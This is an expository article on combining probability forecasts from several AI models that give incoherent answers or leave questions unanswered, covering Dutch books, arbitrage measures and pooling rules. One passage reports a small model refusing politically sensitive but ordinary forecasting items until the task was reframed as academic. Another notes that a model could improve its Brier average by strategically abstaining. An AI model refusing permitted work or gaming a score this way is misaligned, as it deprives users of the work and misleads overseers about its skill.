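# Combining probability forecasts from several AI models that contradict themselves or decline to answer

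## The problem of pooling forecasts that contradict each other or are missing

Forecast pooling is the practice of combining several probability estimates for the same events into one. Decision analysts developed it for panels of human experts, such as stock market analysts and geopolitical forecasters. Panels can now also consist of AI models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) describe the best AI forecasting systems as approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The simplest way to pool is to average, which causes few problems as long as each member's probabilities are consistent with one another and each member answers every question. AI models often give inconsistent probabilities and sometimes leave questions unanswered.

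Suppose an overseer, the person or institution that collects the forecasts, combines them and acts on the result, asks three models for the probabilities that A happens, that B happens, and that both happen. For example, A might be that Google's stock outperforms the Nasdaq index next quarter, and B that the US economy grows in the same quarter. The models give the following answers.

| | A | B | A and B |
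|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Model 3 | 0.80 | no answer | 0.55 |

The spread in the first column is ordinary disagreement. Model 2 has a worse problem because its own forecasts contradict each other. It gives "A and B" a probability of 0.35 and B alone 0.20, but "A and B" cannot be likelier than B, since B happens whenever both do. The overseer can tell that something is wrong, but not whether 0.20 is too low, 0.35 is too high, or both are off. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy when people make it. *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in language models' forecasts, reports it on 0 to 10% of English test items, depending on the model.

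Model 3 gave no probability for B, but its other forecasts limit what that probability could consistently be. It gave "A and B" 0.55, so its probability for B must be at least 0.55. It also gave A 0.80, and because the probability that at least one of the two events happens cannot exceed 1, its probability for B can be at most 0.75. Any value in this range is higher than the probability that either of the other models gave B.

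None of the obvious shortcuts is safe. The overseer could keep only Model 1, whose answers are complete and consistent, but that discards two thirds of the panel for reasons unrelated to whether Model 1 is right. Deleting the faulty answers requires knowing which of Model 2's answers are faulty. Taking the numbers at face value makes the decision depend on how the question is worded. An overseer who takes precautions against B whenever its probability is above 0.30 would take none based on Model 2's answer about B, but would take them based on the same model's answer about "A and B".

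### Events, forecasts and scores

In this literature, an event is any statement that will turn out true or false. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, is the source of the Google example. It distinguishes basic events from complex events, which are built from basic ones using "and", "or" and "not". A probability forecast is an event paired with a number between 0 and 1. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Model 1's three forecasts are coherent because they all follow from a distribution that gives 0.30 to both events happening, 0.40 to A alone, 0.10 to B alone and 0.20 to neither. Model 2's forecasts are incoherent because they would require a probability of −0.15 for B alone.

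Once the outcome is known, the overseer can grade a forecast, usually with the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review*. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If A happens, Model 1 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, Model 2 scores 0.16 and Model 3 scores 0.04, which is the best. If A does not happen, the scores are 0.49, 0.36 and 0.64, and Model 3 does worst because it gave A the highest probability. A score on one question is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts, so overseers average the score over many questions. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

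Because the Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose a model believes that A has probability 0.70 and reports some number r. Its expected Brier score is 0.70 × (1 − r)² + 0.30 × r², which simplifies to 0.21 + (r − 0.70)². This is lowest, and therefore best, when r is 0.70; exaggerating to 0.90 would raise it from 0.21 to 0.25. If the difference were not squared, an honest report of 0.70 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 only 0.30, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. A score whose expected value is best under an honest report is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one, and so is the baseline score of the forecasting platform Metaculus, which Aitchison and colleagues use. The baseline score is based on the logarithm of the forecast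 and gives 0 points to a forecast of 50% and 100 to one that was certain and correct.

A low average Brier score is evidence that forecasts are accurate, meaning close to what happened. Calibration is a different property, which *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) explains with a meteorologist who gives rain a probability of 2/3. Nobody can check that judgment on a single day, but it should rain on about two thirds of the days with that forecast. If it rains on only half of them, the meteorologist is miscalibrated, and anyone who knows this can still use the forecasts by reading every 2/3 as 1/2.

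A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell true statements from false ones. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models about 208 statements from a prediction market, 107 of which turned out to be true. A forecaster who answered 0.51 to every statement would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.25.

Coherence concerns whether one forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, regardless of what happens. Li, He and Li (2026) give an example in *Beyond Calibration* of a system that puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 but, when asked the negative question about the same case, puts the chance that it is unsupported at 0.6. Checking calibration only on the first kind of question would not reveal the contradiction. A coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch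 Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

An overseer can check forecasts for coherence as soon as they arrive, but can judge their accuracy only after the events have resolved, and their calibration only after many events have. So Model 2's incoherence is already plain, while Model 1 may be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell yet.

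### Where the problem came from

Researchers studied incoherent judgments before they considered pooling them. Lindley and colleagues gave an example in which one of the three had estimated the probabilities of the possible causes of another's death as 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for unnatural causes. These four categories cover every possible cause, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.95. Lindley and colleagues compared the assessor to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not quite satisfy plane geometry, and who uses the laws of geometry to correct them. The laws of probability could be used to correct beliefs in the same way. They also remarked that, formally, it makes no difference whether two conflicting estimates come from one person using two methods or from two people.

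In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues applied this kind of correction to college undergraduates' estimates of the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, and for each student a program searched for the probability distribution closest to those estimates.

*Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) moves from one judge to a panel of experts who judge different but overlapping sets of events, some simple and some complex. Their combined judgments will probably be incoherent even if each expert is careful. Osherson and Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle (CAP), which takes the panel's forecast to be the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the numbers its members gave.

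*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) named the two difficulties that the three-model panel displays. Averaging requires each expert to be coherent and to respond to every query, but real experts may contradict themselves and may prefer to judge only the events they feel comfortable judging. The earlier paper on algorithms had already illustrated both problems with tables of three imaginary judges. One of them, Chris, gives an event a probability of 0.00 and the conjunction of that event with another 0.60, which is a cruder form of Model 2's mistake.

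### From human experts to AI models

The formal problem is the same for AI models. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, treat the beliefs of a language model and the merging of expert forecasts as two applications of the same mathematics. The circumstances differ considerably, though, and some of the differences help the overseer.

An overseer can ask a model far more questions than an expert would answer. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models about stock returns for 100 combinations of stock and date. Li and colleagues made 3,360 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, for less than eight US cents. Lindley and colleagues complained that nobody can measure one person's belief repeatedly and independently, because people remember what they said before. A model in a fresh session doesn't remember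 its earlier answers, so an overseer can ask it hundreds of related questions and check whether the answers contradict each other.

The same lack of memory probably causes some of the contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, to mimic users who ask separately, so a model asked about "A and B" had no access to the answer it gave about B. A human expert with both answers on one sheet of paper could at least notice a contradiction.

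Shared training data makes pooling less useful to the overseer. Pooling helps to the extent that the members' errors differ and cancel, but models from different companies learn from largely the same public internet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is rough. The human range comes from earlier literature, and each error is the gap between a forecast and the same outcome, so even two forecasters who always said 0.5 would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also lists similar architectures and similar fine-tuning as possible causes of the correlation, alongside training data.

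Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models give the same wrong answer more often, even when they come from different providers. Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4's were less similar. An overseer with three models may therefore have the equivalent of fewer than three independent opinions.

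The analogy between AI models and human experts is weakest when they decline to answer. An expert who skips a question usually feels they don't know enough, and Predd and colleagues suggested treating abstention as an expression of ignorance. A model may decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. In Douven's experiment, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B at first refused 22.6% of the items because they were politically sensitive, but it answered most of them after a short message presented the task as an academic exercise. Gemini Flash at first ignored the required format on 88% of the items, so Douven's software could not read a probability from its answers. One follow-up request recovered most of those. After all the retries, 12 of 3,120 answers were still missing.

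The overseer's instructions can also create gaps. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports 419 missing forecasts across its models, and 38% of the refusals occurred under a single prompt, which told the models to give no forecast if they believed they could not make one. A missing forecast is any case in which the overseer has no usable number, and an abstention is a missing forecast that the model chose by saying that it will not or cannot answer. The blank in Model 3's row is a missing forecast, but the table alone doesn't show whether it is an abstention.

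### Three families of answer

The oldest response is to average the forecasts. An overseer can take the arithmetic mean of the panel's probabilities for each event, which statisticians call a linear pool, or average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability, which gives a logarithmic pool. Either pool can give more weight to models with better records. The overseer must decide separately whether to leave Model 3 out of the average for B, where its forecast is missing, or fill in a stand-in number.

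Projection methods, which include CAP, adjust the whole table together, replacing the panel's numbers with a coherent set as close to them as possible under some measure of distance. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a post on a philosophy blog, calls changing the experts' numbers as little as possible "minimal mutilation". Projection still works when forecasts are missing, because the distance can be measured over only the numbers that exist. A difficulty is how much weight to give each expert when they judge different events and some give more numbers than others.

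Averaging and projection both work on answers the overseer already has. Scoring rules that allow abstention apply earlier, when the models decide whether and how to answer, and they assign a definite score to declining. That score is hard to choose. If the overseer averages Brier scores over answered questions only, a model can improve its average by skipping questions where its honest forecast is near 0.5, because those have the highest expected penalty, about 0.25 each. If the overseer instead gives every missing forecast the worst possible score of 1, a model that knows nothing about B will do better by answering 0.5 than by abstaining.

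## What coherence means and how far AI models fall short of it

Model 2's contradiction is easy to see because it involves only two numbers. Three or more forecasts can be inconsistent even when every pair is consistent, so the overseer needs a test that works for any set of events.

The test starts from the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish, which Andrews and Sarkar call atoms. For A and B there are four: both happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither happens. A probability distribution gives each atom a probability of at least 0, and these probabilities sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which it happens, so the probability of A is that of "both" plus that of "only A". Forecasts are coherent when a single distribution over the atoms yields all of them.

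Write a, b and c for a model's forecasts of A, B and "A and B". Only one assignment of probabilities to the atoms could yield them: c for both, a − c for only A, b − c for only B, and 1 − a − b + c for neither. These always sum to 1, so the forecasts are coherent exactly when none of the four is negative. That gives four inequalities:

- c ≥ 0
- c ≤ a
- c ≤ b
- c ≥ a + b − 1

Model 1 passes all of them, and Model 2 fails c ≤ b. For Model 3, the last two give the limits on its missing forecast for B.

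The three forecasts can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The inequalities then define a solid with four flat faces and corners at (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Each corner is the forecast of someone who knows which atom will occur, and every other coherent point is a weighted average of the corners, with the atoms' probabilities as weights. The solid is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two coherent points stays inside it. The same holds for any finite set of events, with one corner per atom. But the number of atoms can double with every basic event, so 20 unrelated events have more than a million. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that small groups of related forecasts remain quick to check, but that checking all the forecasts together is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as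 the set grows.

### The bet that cannot lose

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence to betting, with each forecast as a price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes the forecaster lose in every possible outcome. Under de Finetti's theorem, as Andrews (2026) presents it in *Revealed Rationality*, no Dutch book exists if and only if some probability distribution yields all the forecasts.

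The bettor buys a ticket on B from Model 2 for 0.20 and sells the model a ticket on "A and B" for 0.35, gaining 0.15 before the outcomes are known.

| Outcome | Bettor receives on B | Bettor pays on "A and B" | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Nobody can do this to Model 1, because its forecasts come from a single probability distribution. Under that distribution, each ticket's price equals its average payout, so any combination of tickets has an average profit of zero and cannot make money in every outcome.

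Larger tickets would bring a larger profit, so a measure of incoherence needs a limit on the bets. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1 and define the arbitrage profit as

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, negative for a bet against. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i covers atom j and 0 otherwise. The sum is what the bettor wins if atom j occurs, the minimum is the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the best worst outcome that any set of bets can achieve. Standard linear programming software solves this. For Model 2, the best plan is to stake half a unit on each of the two tickets, which guarantees a win of 0.075.

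The same number measures how far the forecasts lie from the coherent region. Lowering Model 2's forecast for "A and B" from 0.35 to 0.275 and raising its forecast for B from 0.20 to 0.275 would make the set coherent, with each forecast moving by 0.075. If both moved by less than that, they would not close the 0.15 gap between them.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two numbers are always equal. The bettor's profit in the worst outcome is also the lowest average profit over all probability distributions, since an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. By the minimax theorem, a standard result on games of this form, the best profit the bettor can guarantee is the same if the distribution is chosen before the bets. Against a known distribution, the bettor does best by staking everything on the event whose forecast differs most from the distribution's probability, and earns that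 difference on average. The arbitrage profit is therefore the smallest possible limit on how far any forecast must move to make the set coherent. Incoherent forecasts lie at a positive distance from the coherent region, and the bettor can guarantee a profit equal to that distance, which completes the proof of de Finetti's theorem. Projection uses the same geometry but often measures distance differently.

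### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

To measure incoherence this way, Andrews and Sarkar needed events whose logical relations they knew in advance, so they used stock returns. They drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for 100 stock-days in all. For each stock-day, they gave the model the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four bins: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a rise of at least one standard deviation. Four bins can form 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and they asked the model about each event in a separate session.

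Most of the tests used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that had looked unusually coherent in early trials. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.002 per unit staked, and the profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. In one especially bad draw, it gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "one or the other", although the first two sum to 0.7833. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but all three together are not, so a bettor who spreads one unit equally over the three events gains 0.011 whatever the stock does. The model answered to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of only 0.00005.

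The other 14 models did worse, with the bettor's mean profit reaching 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, a bettor can make a sure profit of 0.25 against a forecaster who answers 0.5 to all 14 questions, by staking a quarter of a unit against each of the four single bins, collecting 0.50 and paying out 0.25 on the one bin that occurs. By this measure, Mistral Small 3.2 was not much more coherent than that forecaster.

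Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score. This is probably partly because next-day returns are so hard to predict that even a better model can score only slightly better. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these questions. The difference between how much coherence and accuracy vary might be smaller on questions where knowledge is more useful.

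The two rankings still had a rank correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Some of the models had training data from after the test period and may have known the outcomes, which would distort their Brier scores, but their arbitrage profits would still measure incoherence. The correlation also doesn't show that making a given model more coherent would make it more accurate, because general ability could raise both. Daniel Paleka and colleagues found a similar pattern across models in earlier consistency checks.

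GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were less coherent when the events had richer logical links. When Andrews and Sarkar showed the model two stocks at once and added questions about joint outcomes, such as both stocks falling sharply, the bettor's mean profit rose by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Some increase was inevitable, because an extra event can give the bettor new opportunities and never removes one. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of the same size, eight events each, in which the joint events either added up exactly to one of the single events or were spread across several. The sets whose joint events added up to a single event produced more profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

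The wording of the request also affected coherence. Andrews and Sarkar added one-line notes from the requester that were irrelevant to the stock, and most of them increased incoherence, including one about having had coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases, up to about ten times the baseline, came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the requester admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Relevant information did not reliably reduce incoherence. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each bin reduced it, while a recent headline about the company increased it.

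Asking related questions together helped most. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same query lowered the profit, but pairing events that were neither opposites nor nested raised it. When one query contained all 14 events, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds.

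### Noise and bias

That last result matters to an overseer because repetition removes random error but not systematic error. An older experiment suggested that much of the error is systematic. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models of the time, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of weather and political events. They combined the answers into expressions that would equal zero if the answers were coherent, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). This expression has two plus terms and two minus terms, and it averaged close to zero. Expressions with more plus terms than minus terms came out positive, as they do with human subjects.

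Zhu and Griffiths explain this by supposing that each answer starts from a coherent probability and then shifts towards 0.5. If a model moves every answer a fifth of the way, a probability of θ becomes 0.8θ + 0.1. The answers to A and "not A" still sum to 1, so an overseer who checks only opposites would miss the bias. But the answers to "both A and B", "only A", "only B" and "neither" sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

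*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates noise from bias in seven newer models. In a typical item, a model sees a news source's track record and the source's report on a claim. In separate calls, it then gives the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probabilities that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. The last three answers imply a value for the first, and the gap between that value and the model's direct answer measures its incoherence. The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

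Potash asked some items in three wordings to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), or roughly 6 percentage points for probabilities near one half. After Potash removed the variation due to wording, the gap was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. The corrected figure can exceed the plain average because it is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps extra weight. Averaging GLM's answers over several wordings would therefore reduce its contradictions a good deal, but most of Gemini's would remain. In every model, items with larger gaps also had larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth, but the overseer can still use a large gap as a warning before any event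 has resolved.

### Coherent and wrong, calibrated and incoherent

A forecaster who is certain and wrong can still be perfectly coherent, so a low arbitrage profit is hard to interpret when a model's answers are mostly close to 0 or 1. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions that take two steps to answer. If the model already has the answer to the first step, it should be at least as confident as it was about the whole question. When they asked the model to state its confidence, it broke this rule in only 4.9% of cases, mostly because it was nearly certain of everything. When they instead measured confidence by how often the model gave the same answer in 16 attempts, it broke the rule in 31% of cases. Dragonevskiy found the same pattern in a small 7-billion-parameter model whose probabilities were almost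 perfectly coherent and nearly all close to 0 or 1.

A model can be well calibrated on both a question and its negation and still contradict itself. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of quarter, and B happens in 70% of one kind and 30% of the other. A model that recognises the kind of quarter and gives B a probability of 0.7 or 0.3 accordingly is well calibrated on that question. If it always answers 0.5 when asked whether B will fail to happen, it is well calibrated on that question too, because B fails to happen half the time. But its two answers sum to 1.2 in one kind of quarter and 0.8 in the other, so a bettor can profit from them every quarter.

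Li and colleagues measured such sums for 480 pairs of a statement about a label and its negation. The sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average for Jev. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and 0.293 when Li and colleagues computed them from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its first word. By that second method, Qwen gave both the statement and its negation less than 0.5 in 196 of the 480 pairs. Because the two methods gave such different results for the same model on the same questions, the overseer has to decide what counts as the model's probability before judging whether it is coherent.

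### Whether separate answers express one set of beliefs

De Finetti's theorem describes a forecaster willing to bet at all its stated prices at once. It isn't obvious that a language model does this when it answers three questions in three sessions. Matta and colleagues point out that a coherence violation alone cannot show whether the model's beliefs are incoherent or its answers measure those beliefs badly.

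In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used forecasting questions to test whether three models followed basic rules of probability in separate chats and within a single chat. One such rule is that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a sure-profit bet for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the share of such scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

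The single-chat result is weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than it looks. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the options together can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up. The same caution applies to the near-zero profit that Andrews and Sarkar got from asking all 14 questions at once.

Dragonevskiy offers a reason why even a very well-trained model might give answers that disagree. Suppose the training text has two authors with recognisable styles, and one asserts a claim that the other denies. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when the question resembles the first author's style than when it resembles the second's. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a bettor can buy the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, gaining 0.2 whether or not it is true. More data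 would not close the gap, because each answer correctly predicts the text. However, the argument concerns pure text prediction, and companies train their assistants further afterwards. Dragonevskiy's own evidence comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters, which gave different probabilities to the same statement in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the most capable models' answers reflect a common underlying estimate. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each of nine models 16 different prompts about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision with stated costs. Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable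 models, this number ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time.

But the estimate varied with the model's reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, differences in that reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated. The study also covered only one uncertain fact at a time. It shows that a model uses roughly the same estimate to answer different questions about B, but not that its estimates for A, B and "A and B" are consistent with each other.

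Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to read probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models. For pairs of statements and the conditionals linking them, the median adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. These adjustments are small, but the statements concerned settled facts, such as the locations of cities, and the numbers partly reflect how the researchers trained the classifiers. The results are therefore little evidence of how coherent the same models' stated forecasts of future events would be.

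On this evidence, a capable model's separate answers are probably best understood as noisy readings of related estimates that the model partly forms anew in each session. If so, Model 2's 0.20 and 0.35 may be less like one forecaster's mistake than like the opinions of two forecasters with the same training, one who thinks B unlikely and one who gives it a probability of at least 0.35. Lindley and colleagues remark that conflicting estimates require the same mathematics whether they come from one person or two. That remark would then apply to a single model, and the overseer would already be pooling forecasts before adding a second one.

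The sure-profit argument is somewhat weaker as a criticism of the model, but it still applies to the overseer, because anyone who acts on all three numbers holds inconsistent prices, whatever produced them. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a test, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, adds that a model may interpret a question differently when the instructions or the available answers change, so some apparent contradictions may be answers to slightly different questions.

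An overseer can reduce the contradictions by asking a model all the related questions in one session, but this removes most of their value as a warning, since the model may simply have adjusted its forecasts to be consistent. Asking the questions in separate sessions first, and in several wordings, preserves that warning. It also shows whether Model 2's low forecast for B was a one-time error, which averaging would correct, or whether it consistently contradicts the model's forecast for "A and B", in which case averaging would leave the contradiction in place.

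## Averaging the forecasts and when the average is itself incoherent

If model i gives event E the probability pᵢ(E) and has weight wᵢ, the linear pool for E is the weighted average

p(E) = w₁p₁(E) + w₂p₂(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E).

No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1.

The linear pool is coherent if every model is coherent and answers every question. Each model's forecasts then come from a probability distribution over the atoms, and the weighted average of those distributions is also a distribution, which gives every event its pooled probability. Geometrically, the pool stays inside the coherent region because that region is convex.

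The proof assumes that each model's forecasts are coherent and that every model answers every question. The three-model panel meets neither condition. Averaging the available answers gives 0.70 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.40 for "A and B", which is incoherent because A and B together can't be more likely than B alone. Breaking either assumption is enough to cause this kind of incoherence.

| Models averaged | A | B | A and B | Failed premise |
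|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Model 2 is incoherent |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.425 | Model 3 gave no forecast for B |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | both |

The second row is more surprising because neither model contradicts itself. The average for B uses only Model 1's forecast, while the average for "A and B" also includes Model 3's 0.55. If Model 3 had given B any probability consistent with its other answers, the average for B would have been at least 0.475 and the pool would have been coherent.

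Missing answers are worse than incoherent ones in one respect. They can make the arbitrage profit against the average exceed the average of the profits against the members. This cannot happen when every model answers everything, because the profit is a distance from a convex region. For example, a bettor can make 0.075 from Model 2 and nothing from Model 1, but only 0.0125 from their average. When answers are missing, a bettor can make nothing from Model 1 or Model 3 alone, but 0.0125 from their average. A bettor can make 0.05 from the average of all three models, which is twice the average profit against the individual models.

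### Other rules, applied event by event

The main alternatives to the mean can be incoherent even when both premises hold. The median is the panel's middle forecast for each event, so one extreme forecast cannot move it far. But if three coherent models forecast three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, the three medians may not add up to 1.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Sum |
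|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Third model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A bettor who buys a ticket on each outcome at the median prices pays 0.9 and always receives 1.

The logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds, has the same weakness. If one model gives three exclusive outcomes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, pooling each outcome separately yields 0.50, 0.21 and 0.21, which sum to about 0.93.

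Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 0.5, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor d greater than 1:

log-odds of p = (d/n) × (sum of the members' log-odds).

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) sets d to √3 (about 1.73), a value Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed on theoretical grounds. If every model forecasts 0.70, the extremized forecast is 0.81. If every model gives three exclusive outcomes one third each, the extremized forecasts are 0.23 each, which sum to 0.69 instead of 1.

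All three rules treat an event and its opposite symmetrically, so their forecasts for A and "not A" still sum to 1, and checking that sum would again reveal no incoherence.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2023) reviews an earlier theorem that explains why such examples exist. With three or more outcomes, only the linear pool always turns coherent forecasts into a coherent forecast, leaves unanimous forecasts unchanged, and computes each event's probability from the panel's forecasts for that event alone. The median and the event-by-event logarithmic pool meet the last two requirements, so each must produce an incoherent forecast for some coherent panel. Extremizing can change unanimous forecasts, so the theorem doesn't settle its case, but the example of three equal outcomes shows that it can also produce an incoherent forecast.

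### Renormalising

When the outcomes are exclusive and cover every possibility, the overseer can divide each pooled probability by their sum. This works well for the medians, which become one third each. The log-odds example becomes 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. If the overseer instead applies the logarithmic pool to the whole distribution, by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then dividing by the sum, the result is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The order of the steps therefore changes the forecast.

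Renormalising can also change a probability that all the models agree on. Suppose one model gives three outcomes 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. Both give the first outcome 0.40, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.47, because disagreement lowers the geometric means of the other two. If the overseer had merged those two into "anything else", the pool would have given the first outcome 0.40. The forecast for an outcome therefore depends on how finely the overseer divides the alternatives.

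The repair also can't be applied to most sets of questions. The panel's averages for A, B and "A and B" sum to 1.40, but the laws of probability don't require those three numbers to have any particular sum. The overseer could ask the models about the four atoms instead, but there are soon too many atoms to ask about as the number of events grows.

### The case for each rule

Neyman and Roughgarden link the choice of pool to the score that the overseer cares about. They calculate how much better each forecast scores if the event happens than if it doesn't, average this difference over the panel, and choose the forecast whose difference equals that average. Under the Brier score, the difference for a forecast of p is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, so the method gives the linear pool. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the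 difference is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds, and the method gives the logarithmic pool.

They also prove that if a client pays a consultant according to a scoring rule, and the consultant pays each panel member its weighted share under the same rule, the matching pool gives the consultant the highest guaranteed profit. That profit is the same whatever happens. For example, if A happens, the panel's mean forecast of 0.70 has a Brier score of 0.090, while the three members' scores average 0.097. If A doesn't happen, the scores are 0.490 and 0.497. The pool's score is better by 0.0067 in both cases.

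That gap equals the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean. Aitchison and colleagues use this identity to explain why varied panels do well. The identity guarantees that the mean scores better than the members do on average, but not that it scores better than the best member. It also doesn't show that more disagreement makes a panel more accurate, as Douven points out. Forecasts of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 have four times the spread of the panel's forecasts for A but the same mean, so the pool scores no better, and the gap is larger only because the members score worse on average.

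The logarithmic pool has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose two models give A probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and then the panel sees a report that is four times as likely if A is going to happen as if it isn't. With the logarithmic pool, the overseer gets 0.80 whether the models update before pooling or the overseer updates the pooled forecast. With the linear pool, the overseer gets 0.72 if the models update first and 0.80 if the overseer updates the pooled forecast.

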